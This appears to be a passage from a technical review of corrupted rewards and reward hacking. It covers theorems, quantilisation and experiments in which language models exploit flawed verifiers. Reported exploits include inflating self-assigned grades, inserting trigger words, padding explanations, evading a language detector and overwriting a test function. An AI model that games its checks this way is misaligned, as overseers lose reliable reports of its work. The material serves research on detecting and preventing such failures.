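A robot that can be in one of two rooms is a minimal example of the theorem. In each of 100 rounds, it can be in the kitchen, where its reward sensor reads 0, or in the shower, where the sensor reads 1. In world A, the sensor is accurate, and the owner wants the robot to scrub the shower. In world B, the owner wants the robot in the kitchen, so the true reward is 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the shower, and both readings are wrong.

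| | Kitchen | Shower |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward in both worlds | 0 | 1 |
| True reward in world A | 0 | 1 |
| True reward in world B | 1 | 0 |

If the robot spends k rounds in the shower, its regret is 100 − k in world A and k in world B. It cannot choose a different k for each world, because it sees the same things in both. Staying in the shower the whole time gives a regret of 0 in world A and 100 in world B. Tossing a coin each round gives an expected regret of 50 in either world, which is the theorem's limit. So by this measure, the robot can do no better than to ignore its sensor.

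### Two false states among many

Everitt and colleagues' second theorem makes the problem much easier for the learner. The designer may guarantee that some states are safe, which leaves n states whose rewards might be false. At most a few of these rewards are actually false, and two false rewards are enough for the result to hold. The learner can reach any state and stay there. States with high true reward are also common. For any level δ, at most a fraction δ of the n states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them have a true reward of one half or more.

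The theorem concerns two idealised agents. One maximises the observed reward. The other is a Bayesian agent, which starts with a probability for every possible world (its prior), updates these probabilities as it observes rewards, and maximises the true reward it expects. It treats the observed reward as evidence and has no interest in a high reading for its own sake. Even so, there are classes of worlds that meet all these conditions in which the long-run average regret of both agents is

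$$1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

per round. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so for large n this is nearly the worst possible.

Ten states are enough to illustrate the construction. Each state has its own action that leads directly to it, and the observed rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0.

| | State 1 | States 2 to 9 | State 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 1.0 |
| True reward if nothing is false | 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 1.0 |
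| True reward if two states are false | 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.1 |

The agent that maximises observed reward tries every state and then settles in state 10. In the world of the last row, it earns 0.1 per round instead of a possible 1.0, a loss of 0.9 (1 − 1/10). One false reward makes a poor state look like the best, and the other hides the best state.

A Bayesian agent that considers most rewards accurate also settles in state 10, with the same result. A more suspicious agent might distrust perfect scores and prefer state 9, but the class of worlds also includes one where state 9's true reward is 0.1 and state 1's is 1.0. Whichever state the agent prefers after seeing all ten readings, that state is the worst choice in some world consistent with the readings.

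This argument assumes a prior under which, in at least one world, an agent that has visited every state expects strictly more true reward from one state than from any other. Otherwise the agent has no single preferred state, which the construction requires. Everitt and colleagues note that almost all priors meet this condition, though some highly uniform ones may not.

An agent that ignored the readings and picked a state at random each round would do better in the worst case. The true rewards in the last row average 0.55, so it would lose 0.45 per round, half as much as the two sophisticated agents. With 1,000 states and only two false rewards, the sophisticated agents would lose 0.999 per round, while the random agent would lose about 0.5. This advantage of random choice is the reason for quantilisation, a method that chooses at random among high-scoring options.

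### Self-observation

More experience doesn't help in these worlds because the learner gets evidence about a state's reward only by being in that state, a property Everitt and colleagues call self-observation. The robot's only evidence about the shower's reward is the sensor's reading of 1 there, and every visit gives the same reading. A reading taken in the kitchen could contradict it only if it carried information about the shower.

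Suppose all rewards are 0 or 1, and the robot observes a reward of 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. It knows that at most one reading is false. The true rewards of kitchen and shower could then be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. The robot can rule out only 1 and 0, which would make both readings false, and it will never be able to rule out more. It can still safely choose the shower, which is at least as good as the kitchen in all three cases. But if both readings are 1, either could be false, so neither room is at least as good as the other in every case.

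The extreme case of self-observation is a system that grades its own work. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to do a task and then grade their own answers from 0 to 1. In one condition, that grade was the reward. On one-sentence news summaries, the Llama model's reward in this condition rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy (measured by overlap with a reference summary) was about 0.05. With an external grader, both were about 0.20.

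In a third condition, the model still gave a grade, but the grade did not affect the reward. Grades for summaries were still about 0.55 too high on average, compared with about 0.92 when they determined the reward. Much of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and control over the reward added the rest. Inflation also did not always destroy performance, since Mistral-7B inflated its grades in single-digit arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right.

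### Are the allowed corruptions unrealistic?

The no-free-lunch theorem allows corruption that reverses every reward, which no ordinary fault does. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, because if corruption can take any form, observed rewards have no connection with true ones.

The limit of one half still holds under much milder corruption. Suppose corruption can only inflate a reward, as tampering does, and affects just one state. The robot's sensor reads 1 in both rooms, and one of the two readings should be 0. A robot that spends a share p of its time in the shower loses p per round if the shower's reading is false and 1 − p if the kitchen's is. At least one of these losses is half or more of the worst possible loss, which is 1. The second theorem likewise needs only two states with false rewards, however many others have true ones.

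One could also assume that every observed reward is within ε of the true one. A learner that chose the state with the highest observed reward would then lose at most 2ε per round. Everitt and colleagues rejected this assumption because all their examples, including the shower and the lagoon, violate it. The objection therefore succeeds only against the first theorem's full generality. Limiting the number of false states does not protect a learner that goes to the state with the highest observed reward, and a useful limit on the size of the errors is not realistic for tampering.

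### Would a good prior rule out the mirror world?

Supervised learning also has no-free-lunch theorems, but few people worry about them. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves one by assuming that every possible labelling is equally likely. With two labels, any algorithm then mislabels about half of the cases it has not seen. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls that assumption absurd for the real world, and argues that learning works if simple explanations get more weight than complicated ones. By the same reasoning, a sensible learner would dismiss the possibility that every reward is secretly reversed.

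A supervised learner that starts out favouring the wrong hypothesis can later see labels that contradict it. But a world and its mirror image always predict the same observations, so the prior alone determines the ratio of their probabilities, whatever the learner observes.

A preference for simplicity may well rule out the mirror world, which needs two extra reversals, but it gives little reason to choose between two descriptions of the house robot that should concern the designer more. In one, the owner wants a clean house and the sensor fails in the shower. In the other, the sensor is accurate and the owner wants a clean house or, failing that, a robot in the shower. Both consist of a rule about cleanliness and an exception for the shower, and they differ only in whether the exception belongs to the sensor or to the owner's wishes. If a preference for simplicity favours the description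 with no faults, it favours the wrong one.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes a similar point about an idealised agent. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied its designers, and no observation can refute that.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined simplicity more formally for a related problem, inferring what people want from what they do. Someone who pursues a goal competently behaves just like someone who has the opposite goal and always does the reverse of what would achieve it. The second description is only slightly longer than the first, because it adds two negations. They argue that some assumption about what people want, or about how they go wrong, must come from outside the observations. Their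 argument is only partly formal, because the length of a description depends on the language used. A prior that included the fact that showers break sensors would solve the robot's problem, but the robot could not have learned that fact from its rewards.

In practice, a learner's default assumptions act as its prior. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, tested this with a game for language models. One of two options pays a point each round, and a source reports the results. After round 4, the payouts may have swapped, or the source may have started to report the opposite of each result. Either change alone flips the reports, so the two produce identical histories. Qwen2.5-72B always called the source a liar when the reports had flipped, and 19% of the time when they had not. A rule of trusting the source unless the reports flip is right in two of the game's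 four situations.

One independently checked result is enough to identify the true situation. With that result in the prompt, three open models recognised a lying source in 93% to 100% of cases but an honest one in 42% to 84%, depending on the model and whether the payouts had swapped. The models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so these figures may understate what they could work out.

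A bias in the training process can also act as a prior. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, compare an agent that reports what it believes with one that predicts what its evaluator will accept. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, both agents earn full reward, and a training method with no bias towards either may produce either. A bias towards honesty could break that tie. But Friedl and colleagues proved that if the evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally under the training objective predicts what the evaluator will accept. The honest agent then earns less reward, so a mild bias towards honesty is not enough.

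### Is the worst case the wrong measure?

A designer who cares about average regret rather than the worst world still faces the no-free-lunch theorem, unless one world in the pair is more likely than the other. For every policy, the regrets in a world and its mirror image add up to M − m, so their equally weighted average is always (M − m)/2. Giving the two worlds different weights means choosing a prior, which leads back to the previous objection.

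Averaging helps more against the second theorem. If two states were chosen at random from 1,000 and their rewards swapped, the state with the highest reading would be one of them only 1 time in 500. Such random errors would reduce an agent's reward very little on average.

Tampering is different because the larger the error, the more it attracts the learner. If a fault raises the reading to the maximum and uncorrupted states give lower readings, an agent that maximises observed reward will end up at the fault, wherever it happens to be. Everitt and colleagues point out that in their examples the corrupt states are precisely the ones the agent prefers, which would be very unlikely if corruption and preference were unrelated.

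They also ran an experiment on a grid of 25 squares. One square had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Between one and four goal squares had a true reward of 0.9, and the empty squares gave 0.1. They trained agents with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action, for a million steps in each of 100 runs. The observed reward averaged about 0.92 per step. The true reward averaged between 0.009 and 0.03, less than the agents would have earned by standing on an empty square. Raising the number of goal squares from one to four made almost no difference, because the agents still spent nearly all their time on the square with the false reward.

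## Training experiments with errors the policy can trigger

In the grid experiment, the agent only had to walk to the square with the false reward, but a language model has to produce the behaviour that a flawed verifier rewards. It may never do so, or it may do so while still answering correctly. Several groups have studied this by training language models on deliberately flawed verifiers and also scoring every response with a correct verifier, which the model does not learn from. This lets them compare true and observed reward at every step.

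### Delay, plateau and collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. Training ran for 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four responses to each. They then repeated the training, each time introducing one kind of error into the verifier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 fresh sums.

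| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Fails half of correct answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Fails correct answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
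| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues distinguish three ways training can go wrong. In a delay, true reward rises more slowly than it would with a correct verifier but ends near the same level. In a plateau, it rises and then stalls well below that level. In a collapse, it falls, usually to almost nothing.

Random errors mostly caused delays, as in the earlier random-flip experiments, though "delay" understates the harm in OLMo's 80.0% result. Systematic false negatives also caused delays, because a model can learn to avoid whatever makes the verifier reject a correct answer. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Its false negative rate started close to 100%, yet both models recovered. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

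Systematic false positives caused the lasting damage. When the verifier accepted any answer within a set distance of the correct one, the false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every response then passed, so the advantages in each group were zero and learning stopped. The models were still better than before training, but part of that improvement may be superficial, because the untrained Qwen model already gets 53.3% of sums right when its sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of its responses, is lowered from 1 to 0.6.

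The collapse in the "python" experiment is harder to reconcile with the theory of random errors. Correct answers always passed, so the true positive rate was 100% and J could not fall below zero. Under those conditions, the share of bad responses never rises in Rad and colleagues' equation. But like the agent with the hard task discussed earlier, the model could only try to be correct. An ordinary attempt was right about one time in five at the start, while an answer containing "python" always passed. As the model shifted from ordinary attempts to "python" answers, it also lost the ability to add.

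### Why one word did more harm than another

The models added the rewarded word and also changed the rest of the answer to fit it. With "Certainly", they learned to open with "Certainly! Let's solve the arithmetic problem step by step" and then mostly reasoned correctly. With "python", they learned to write something like a Python program and then make up its output, since nothing ran the program. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one such response reported −33.0534.

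To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t. They calculate each response's advantage A* from the true rewards, and average it over the n responses that contain the trigger:

$$C(t) = \frac{A^*_1 + A^*_2 + \dots + A^*_n}{n}$$

Suppose two of four responses to a question are correct. The correct ones then have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If a phrase appears in both correct responses and one wrong one, its conditional advantage in this group is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about +0.33. If it appears only in the two wrong responses, its conditional advantage is −1.

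They then picked 51 three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses and trained OLMo3-7B once with each phrase as the trigger. Four of these runs show the pattern.

| Rewarded phrase | Conditional advantage | Starting frequency | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
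| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |

A frequent phrase with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions, which contain those words, and never gave an answer. A rarer phrase with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear, because the model got better at sums by responding in other ways. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus whether frequent or rare, because the model learned them together with correct answers until every response passed.

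Gupta and Joshi summarise this finding by saying that the loss of accuracy follows the product of conditional advantage and starting frequency. Egashira and colleagues plot the two factors against each other but never multiply them, and the results for the four phrases show why a single product would mislead. "Let me verify" has a product slightly below zero and did almost no harm, while accuracy fell more with both phrases that have positive products. The sign of the conditional advantage indicates which kind of failure is possible, and the starting frequency indicates whether a harmful habit is common enough to take hold.

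This has practical drawbacks as a forecasting tool. A designer needs true rewards to calculate the conditional advantage, and must already know the trigger. The trend was also less consistent for single words than for three-word phrases. "Rare" here means about 5%, so the experiment provides little evidence about a behaviour like the coding agent's test edits, which begin at 1%.

### Unreliable triggers and one-sided errors

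Egashira and colleagues also tried triggers that work only some of the time. When the verifier accepted 80% of wrong answers containing "python", training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's true reward first fell as before, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not exploit the trigger, and training went almost as well as with a correct verifier.

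The gap condition from the earlier discussion fits the result at 50% better than Gupta and Joshi's explanation, which is that the conditional advantage is too low. Conditional advantage depends only on true rewards, so making the trigger less reliable does not lower it. A wrong answer has a gap of 1, and a trigger that works with probability p raises its average reward by p, so ρ equals p. At 50% and 80%, ρ is below 1 and a correct answer still earns more. At 100%, a wrong answer with the trigger earns as much as a correct one. This explanation is incomplete because it assumes the model can choose to be correct. Only one attempt in five is correct at the start, so even a 50% trigger earns more reward on average than an ordinary attempt, and it is not clear why neither model adopted it.

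Egashira and colleagues also tested a one-sided error. Their original verifier accepted wrong answers close to the correct value on both sides, while the new one accepted wrong answers only above it, or only below it. The new verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, so its false positive rate at the start of training was lower. Yet both models did worse, especially OLMo, and training could collapse where the two-sided verifier had caused only a plateau.

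An example shows the likely reason. Suppose the correct answer is 100 and the model's answers scatter around the value it aims for. If the verifier accepts everything from 90 to 110, the safest value to aim for is still 100. If it accepts only 100 to 110, the safest value is about 105, because a model that aims for 100 fails whenever it lands slightly low. The smaller region therefore trains the model to overestimate, whereas the larger region doesn't bias its answers in either direction.

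The outcome also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-trained, never wrote "python", so the trigger that ruined the other two models had no effect on it. But the rule accepting nearly correct answers made this model collapse at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%. Errors can also interact. When the verifier rewarded "Certainly" but rejected English, Qwen switched to Chinese and stopped writing "Certainly", and its learning was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed completely. The main patterns held when Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiments with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

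### Seven flawed verifiers and an exact one

Unlike sums, many tasks have answers that can be better or worse, not just right or wrong. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built such a task with an exact true reward. A security policy allows or blocks a software agent's action based on ten facts, such as the tool, the user's role and any previous violations. The model sees the decision and explains it in a few sentences. The facts can combine in only 124,416 ways, so a program can check them all and list every minimal sufficient reason. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of facts that settles the decision whatever the other facts are, but no longer does so if any fact is removed from the set.

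The true reward combines two quantities. Precision P is the share of the cited facts that belong to some minimal sufficient reason. Recall R measures how much of a single minimal sufficient reason the explanation covers, using whichever reason gives the highest figure. The reward is

$$r^* = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

with deductions for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. An explanation that cites eight facts when only three matter has P = 0.375 and R = 1, for a reward of 0.55.

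Arunkumar and colleagues then spoiled the verifier in seven ways and measured each version before training any model against it. They used explanations written from templates, including accurate ones, incomplete ones and ones padded with every available fact. Selection error is the probability that a verifier gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half. It is closely related to J. For pass-or-fail rewards, comparing one good response with one bad one gives

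$$\text{FPR}\cdot\text{FNR} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{TPR}\cdot\text{FPR} + \text{FNR}\cdot\text{TNR}\big) = \frac{1-J}{2}$$

where TNR, the true negative rate, is 1 − FPR. A selection error of 0.5 is therefore the equivalent of J = 0. The second measurement is the average gap between observed and true reward. A verifier with a positive gap is optimistic, and one with a negative gap is pessimistic.

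They trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps against each verifier and scored it on 96 cases from policies it had not seen in training. The model's true reward was 0.731 before training. Where the table has two figures, they come from two random seeds.

| Verifier | Selection error | Average gap | Steps with no signal | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Cannot tell some related facts apart | 0.036 | +0.020 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
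| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Relies on a language model to list the cited facts | 0.090 | −0.067 | 26 | 0.865 |
| Misreads each fact with probability 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each fact with probability 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0, 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each fact with probability 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0 | 0.641 |
| Checks only the decision (outcome-only) | 0.453 | +0.163 | 137 | 0.714 |
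| Ignores irrelevant facts (recall-only) | 0.193 | +0.052 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Checks whether the cited facts settle the decision (sufficiency) | 0.209 | +0.185 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |

The sufficiency verifier has a loophole, because adding facts to a set that already settles a decision cannot unsettle it. The model learned to pad its explanations, and the average number of cited facts rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. At the end of the first run, the verifier scored the held-out explanations at 0.940 on average, while their true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The recall-only verifier has the same loophole, and the model exploited it in the same way.

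With the outcome-only verifier, the model had nothing to exploit and almost nothing to learn from, because nearly every response stated the right decision and all the responses in a group usually received the same reward. The model was not updated in 137 of the 150 steps, and true reward fell slightly.

Misreading facts at random did more harm than one might expect of "noise". With ten facts per case, a 15% chance of misreading each one affects about 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰). The observed reward fell below the true reward in these runs, so a designer watching it would have known that something was wrong. The three verifiers just below the exact one in the table did little or no harm because they usually ranked explanations correctly. The verifier with a missing rule gave scores that were far too low during training, but GRPO-style training cancels an error that affects all responses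 equally.

### How well selection error predicts the damage

Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the true reward lost by comparison with training on exact rewards. They fitted it to the formula

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where s is the selection error and u is the share of steps that produced an update. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, a ratio of 2.3. They conclude that a designer who has to choose should prefer a pessimistic verifier.

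That conclusion depends on the factor u, because the optimistic verifiers did more damage per update but not per run. The recall-only verifier and the one that misreads 15% of facts have the same selection error, about 0.19, and caused about the same damage (0.18 for the first, 0.19 and 0.22 for the second). The recall-only verifier did so in half as many updates, which is why its β is higher. Fitting the published figures to selection error alone gives a slope of about 0.60 for optimistic verifiers and 0.76 for pessimistic ones.

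Arunkumar and colleagues recorded their predictions, then repeated the experiments with different software, a second model (Phi-3.5-mini) and several other changes. The main patterns recurred. The sufficiency verifier caused some damage in all ten new comparisons, though in three it was within two standard errors of zero. Optimistic verifiers again had the larger β, but the uncertainty interval for the ratio of the two β values ran from 1.0 to 10.5.

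The size of the damage did not replicate. Damage from the sufficiency verifier averaged 0.218 in the original experiment and ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. Neither the number of trained parameters nor the numerical precision explained the difference. Training a weak Phi model against the verifier for longer did not produce damage, but giving it more preparatory training raised the damage from 0.017 to 0.087, which suggests that a model needs some competence before it can exploit the loophole. In an experiment that trained on nine real security policies and tested on five others, the task was too easy to leave much to learn, and none of the damage was distinguishable from zero.

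Some of the variation comes from the training method itself. In an early version without gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, a model trained on exact rewards fell to 0.401 on one seed. Because this happened without any verifier error, a single collapsed run is weak evidence against a verifier.

The test before training revealed the sufficiency verifier's loophole because the researchers had included padded explanations among the samples. A loophole that none of the samples exploited would not raise selection error, which depends on which responses a designer thinks to compare, just as J depends on which responses the policy produces.

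### Error rate as a measure

The share of wrong verdicts before training does not correctly rank these experiments by how much harm the errors did. The verifier that rejected English was wrong about nearly every correct answer, yet the models recovered. The one-sided region had fewer errors than the symmetric one but did more harm. The damage depends on whether the wrong verdicts reward a behaviour the model can repeat, and on how that behaviour affects the rest of its work, neither of which is measured by an error rate on the model's current responses.

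False positives can also be common and nearly harmless. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 programming tasks from MBPP, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a replacement set of about a hundred. The original tests accepted more wrong programs and raised the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. After 400 steps, however, the two groups of models differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks, averaged over five seeds, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points.

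Zhang found that false positives did not become more common during training, and that the untrained model already made the same mistakes. The largest category of accepted errors contained 55 different wrong programs, with no sign of a shared trick. Each weak test suite accepts its own mistake, so a model gains little on one task from repeating what passed on another. That may be why the errors did not increase, though Zhang limits the finding to short tasks and small models. The larger test set is also an imperfect measure of true reward, since it rejects some programs that are not clearly wrong.

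A simple check before training predicted where the false rewards would occur. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false rewards the policy later received on each task. But Zhang could not have told from the counts that the errors would do so little harm.

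The artificial triggers of Egashira and colleagues are easier to learn than most mistakes in a test suite, since one word works for every question. Universal triggers also arise without anyone planting them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a language model judged mathematics answers, and 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to give empty responses, which the judge accepted. Since all ten runs used the same judge, one or two seeds can easily give the wrong impression of a verifier. The evidence also covers a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and few of the trained models exceed 32 billion parameters.

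### Predicting when hacking takes over

If an error rate is not enough, a designer might try to simulate the training run. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) did this for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the reward without doing the task. Its main setting is similar to that of the imaginary coding agent. The model solves programming problems from LeetCode, and the prompt mentions that run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the model writes its own version of that function, the verifier runs it and accepts the result. In a second setting, the verifier checks only the examples shown in the problem, so the model can memorise their answers.

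Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the responses are hacks. The share of hacks before training does not determine the onset. Some models that hacked more often before training took much longer to reach it, and the same model reached it at very different steps depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem.

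Their simulator, SimHack, represents the model by its probabilities of producing a correct solution, a hack, or anything else on each training problem. It works in four steps.

1. Estimate the starting probabilities from many responses by the untrained model.
2. Draw simulated responses to the problems scheduled for the next training step.
3. Calculate the advantage of each response within its group, as GRPO does.
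4. Update the probabilities for all problems, including those outside the current batch, and return to step 2.

The replicator equation used earlier also tracks the shares of different behaviours, but it doesn't let a reward on one problem affect another. SimHack estimates these effects between problems from real training runs. In one test, Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then predicted the onset for a model with 4 billion under eight training plans. The median prediction was off by 11.3% on average, while estimates from five real runs of the larger model were off by 23.5%. The rank correlation with actual onsets was 0.85 for the predictions and 0.67 for the estimates from real runs.

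One of the eight plans makes both methods look more accurate, because each has an error of exactly zero on it. Hacking probably never took over within the training period, in which case the scoring rule assigns the last step as the onset. Without that plan, the average errors are about 12.9% and 26.9%, so SimHack is still more accurate.

In the experiments, hacking also starts earlier when the policy samples more responses per problem, probably because this makes a rare hack easier to discover. If each response has an independent 1% chance of being a hack, a group of 16 contains at least one about 15% of the time, and a group of 64 about 47% of the time. Starting with easy problems also tends to speed up hacking. Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering groups the hard problems together late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks. They used SimHack to choose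 four other orderings, which delayed the onset in real training by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard ones.

SimHack needs earlier runs in which a model has already used the loophole, and a detector that recognises the hack. Deng and colleagues had both, across 325 training runs with two known loopholes. SimHack can estimate when a known hack will take over under a new training plan, but it cannot identify a loophole that nobody has found.

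## Extra information and assumptions that restore a guarantee

Theorems show that learning is impossible when any state's reward may be false. A designer can avoid this result in two ways, by assuming that false rewards are rare or by giving the learner evidence that has not been falsified by its own behaviour. The remedies range from the least demanding, which uses only the observed rewards, to the most demanding, which needs a supervisor to rate an action at every step. A simulator for known hacks does not help a designer who has not yet found the loopholes in a verifier.

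### Choosing at random among good options

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, needs no extra information. A quantilising agent visits every state, draws one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. If the highest observed reward is false, an agent that maximises observed reward is certain to choose that state, but a random draw from many states that meet the threshold will usually miss it.

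Everitt and colleagues proved a guarantee for the case where at most q of the n states are false. It relies on the assumptions of their theorem about two false states, including that at most a fraction δ of the states are worth less than δ. The bound then follows in four steps.

1. At least (1−δ)n states pass the threshold. (A false reading may hide a good state, but that uses up one of the q false readings, and the bound still holds.)
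2. At most q of the states that pass have false rewards. In the worst case their true reward is 0, while the others are worth at least δ.
3. A random draw therefore has an expected true reward of at least

$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{(1-\delta)\,n}\right)$$

4. This is largest when 1−δ = √(q/n), where it equals (1−√(q/n))². No state is worth more than 1, so the average regret per round is at most

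$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/n}\right)^2$$

| Share of states with false rewards | Best threshold δ | Bound on regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.53 |

With 1,000 states and two false rewards, the bound is about 0.09. By comparison, the two agents in that theorem can lose 0.999, and the figure for an agent that ignores the readings is about 0.5.

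The usual kinds of randomness in reinforcement learning do not give this protection. Everitt and colleagues give an example of this failure for epsilon-greedy and for softmax, a policy that takes higher-valued actions more often. Suppose one action leads to an uncorrupted state, where the observed and true rewards are both 0.99, and 99 others all lead to the same corrupted state, where the observed reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. Both policies randomise over actions, so they choose the uncorrupted state less than 1% of the time. A quantilising agent randomises over the two states and chooses the uncorrupted one half the time.

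Randomising over whole policies can fail in the same way, since many policies may get their reward from one false state. When an agent cannot earn reward by staying in one state, the general version of the method favours policies that collect reward from many different states. Everitt and colleagues call this version impractical, partly because the agent would have to estimate the value of every fixed policy.

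They also tried the simple version on their grid of 25 squares, where Q-learning earned an average true reward of about 0.01. With four goal squares, quantilising agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With one goal square, they earned between 0.05 and 0.38. Results varied widely from run to run.

Quantilisation protects against tampering only while tampering accounts for a small share of the attempts that earn a high reward. The coding agent that submitted the top-scoring of 100 attempts, each with a 1% chance of being an edit, submitted an edit 63% of the time. If it instead picks at random from the top ten, it submits an edit at most 10% of the time. But if each attempt has a 10% chance of being an edit, this rises to about 88%, because nearly all of the top ten are edits. A hard task has a similar effect, because few honest attempts score well.

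### One checked result

A single true reward is the smallest piece of evidence a designer can add. It is enough to restore a guarantee in Nik Khah's game, where a source that turns dishonest in round 5 misreports every payout from then on.

The table breaks down the language models' wrong verdicts on whether the source was honest. It covers 64 versions of the game in four different wordings, with one checked result in every prompt.

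| Model | Honest source, payouts unchanged | Honest source, payouts swapped | Lying source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16% | 24% | 6% to 7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38% | 58% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 48% | under 1% |

Nearly all the errors were accusations against honest sources, many of them made when nothing in the game had changed. The models could read the prompts well enough, since all three gave the right verdict at least 96% of the time when a prompt stated outright that nothing had changed.

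Irrelevant details influenced the verdicts on honest sources. The Qwen models' accuracy was 24 to 35 points lower when the checked result came from round 6 than when it came from round 5. Llama's accuracy depended more on which letter stood for "honest", which changed it by 21 to 32 points. Neither detail changed the accuracy on lying sources by more than 3.5 points. Adding a matching record reduced Llama's accuracy from 96% to 71%, even though the prompt already gave the answer.

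Nik Khah offers no mechanism for the asymmetry. Within the game, the two verdicts are equally easy, since both require comparing the checked result with the report. Outside the game, one false report proves that a source is unreliable, but most faulty sources are right some of the time, so one true report doesn't prove that a source is reliable. Models that have learned this from ordinary text may keep treating the source as possibly unreliable after a match. That would not explain why the choice of letter matters, though, and telling the models that swapped payouts and lying sources were about equally common did not help.

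The evidence is strongest for the 38% figure. Before the experiment, Nik Khah set rules for discounting results, and under a strict reading they apply to the 58% figure and both of Llama's figures for honest sources.

Even when the models correctly identified the source as lying, this often did not change their choices. A separate prompt asked which of two new options gave a reward, with only the source's reports as evidence. In cases where the Qwen models had identified the lying, they chose the right option only 12% to 20% of the time, because they mostly followed the source's report. Llama chose correctly in 37% to 44% of such cases.

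A single check is enough in the game only because the source's answers are either all true or all false. The coding agent's verifier is mostly accurate about ordinary solutions but always wrong about edits, so a designer who checks one ordinary solution and finds the verdict correct learns nothing about the verdicts on edits.

### A small trusted sample

More checks help more, especially when combined with a large amount of unchecked data. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, studied how much a learner can do when only a share α of its records is genuine and the rest could be anything. The share α may be well below one half, in which case no learner can reliably identify the truth from the data alone.

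In list-decodable learning, the learner may return several answers, and the guarantee is that at least one of them is accurate. Suppose 1,000 people rate a system from 0 to 100, and at least 300 of them are honest. The ratings form three clusters: 300 around 20, 350 around 50 and 350 around 80. The data don't show which cluster came from the honest raters, but the learner can return 20, 50 and 80 as candidates. The list stays short because a false answer needs about as many supporting ratings as the true one. At most three separate groups of 300 fit into 1,000 ratings, and in general about 1/α groups fit, where α is the honest fraction.

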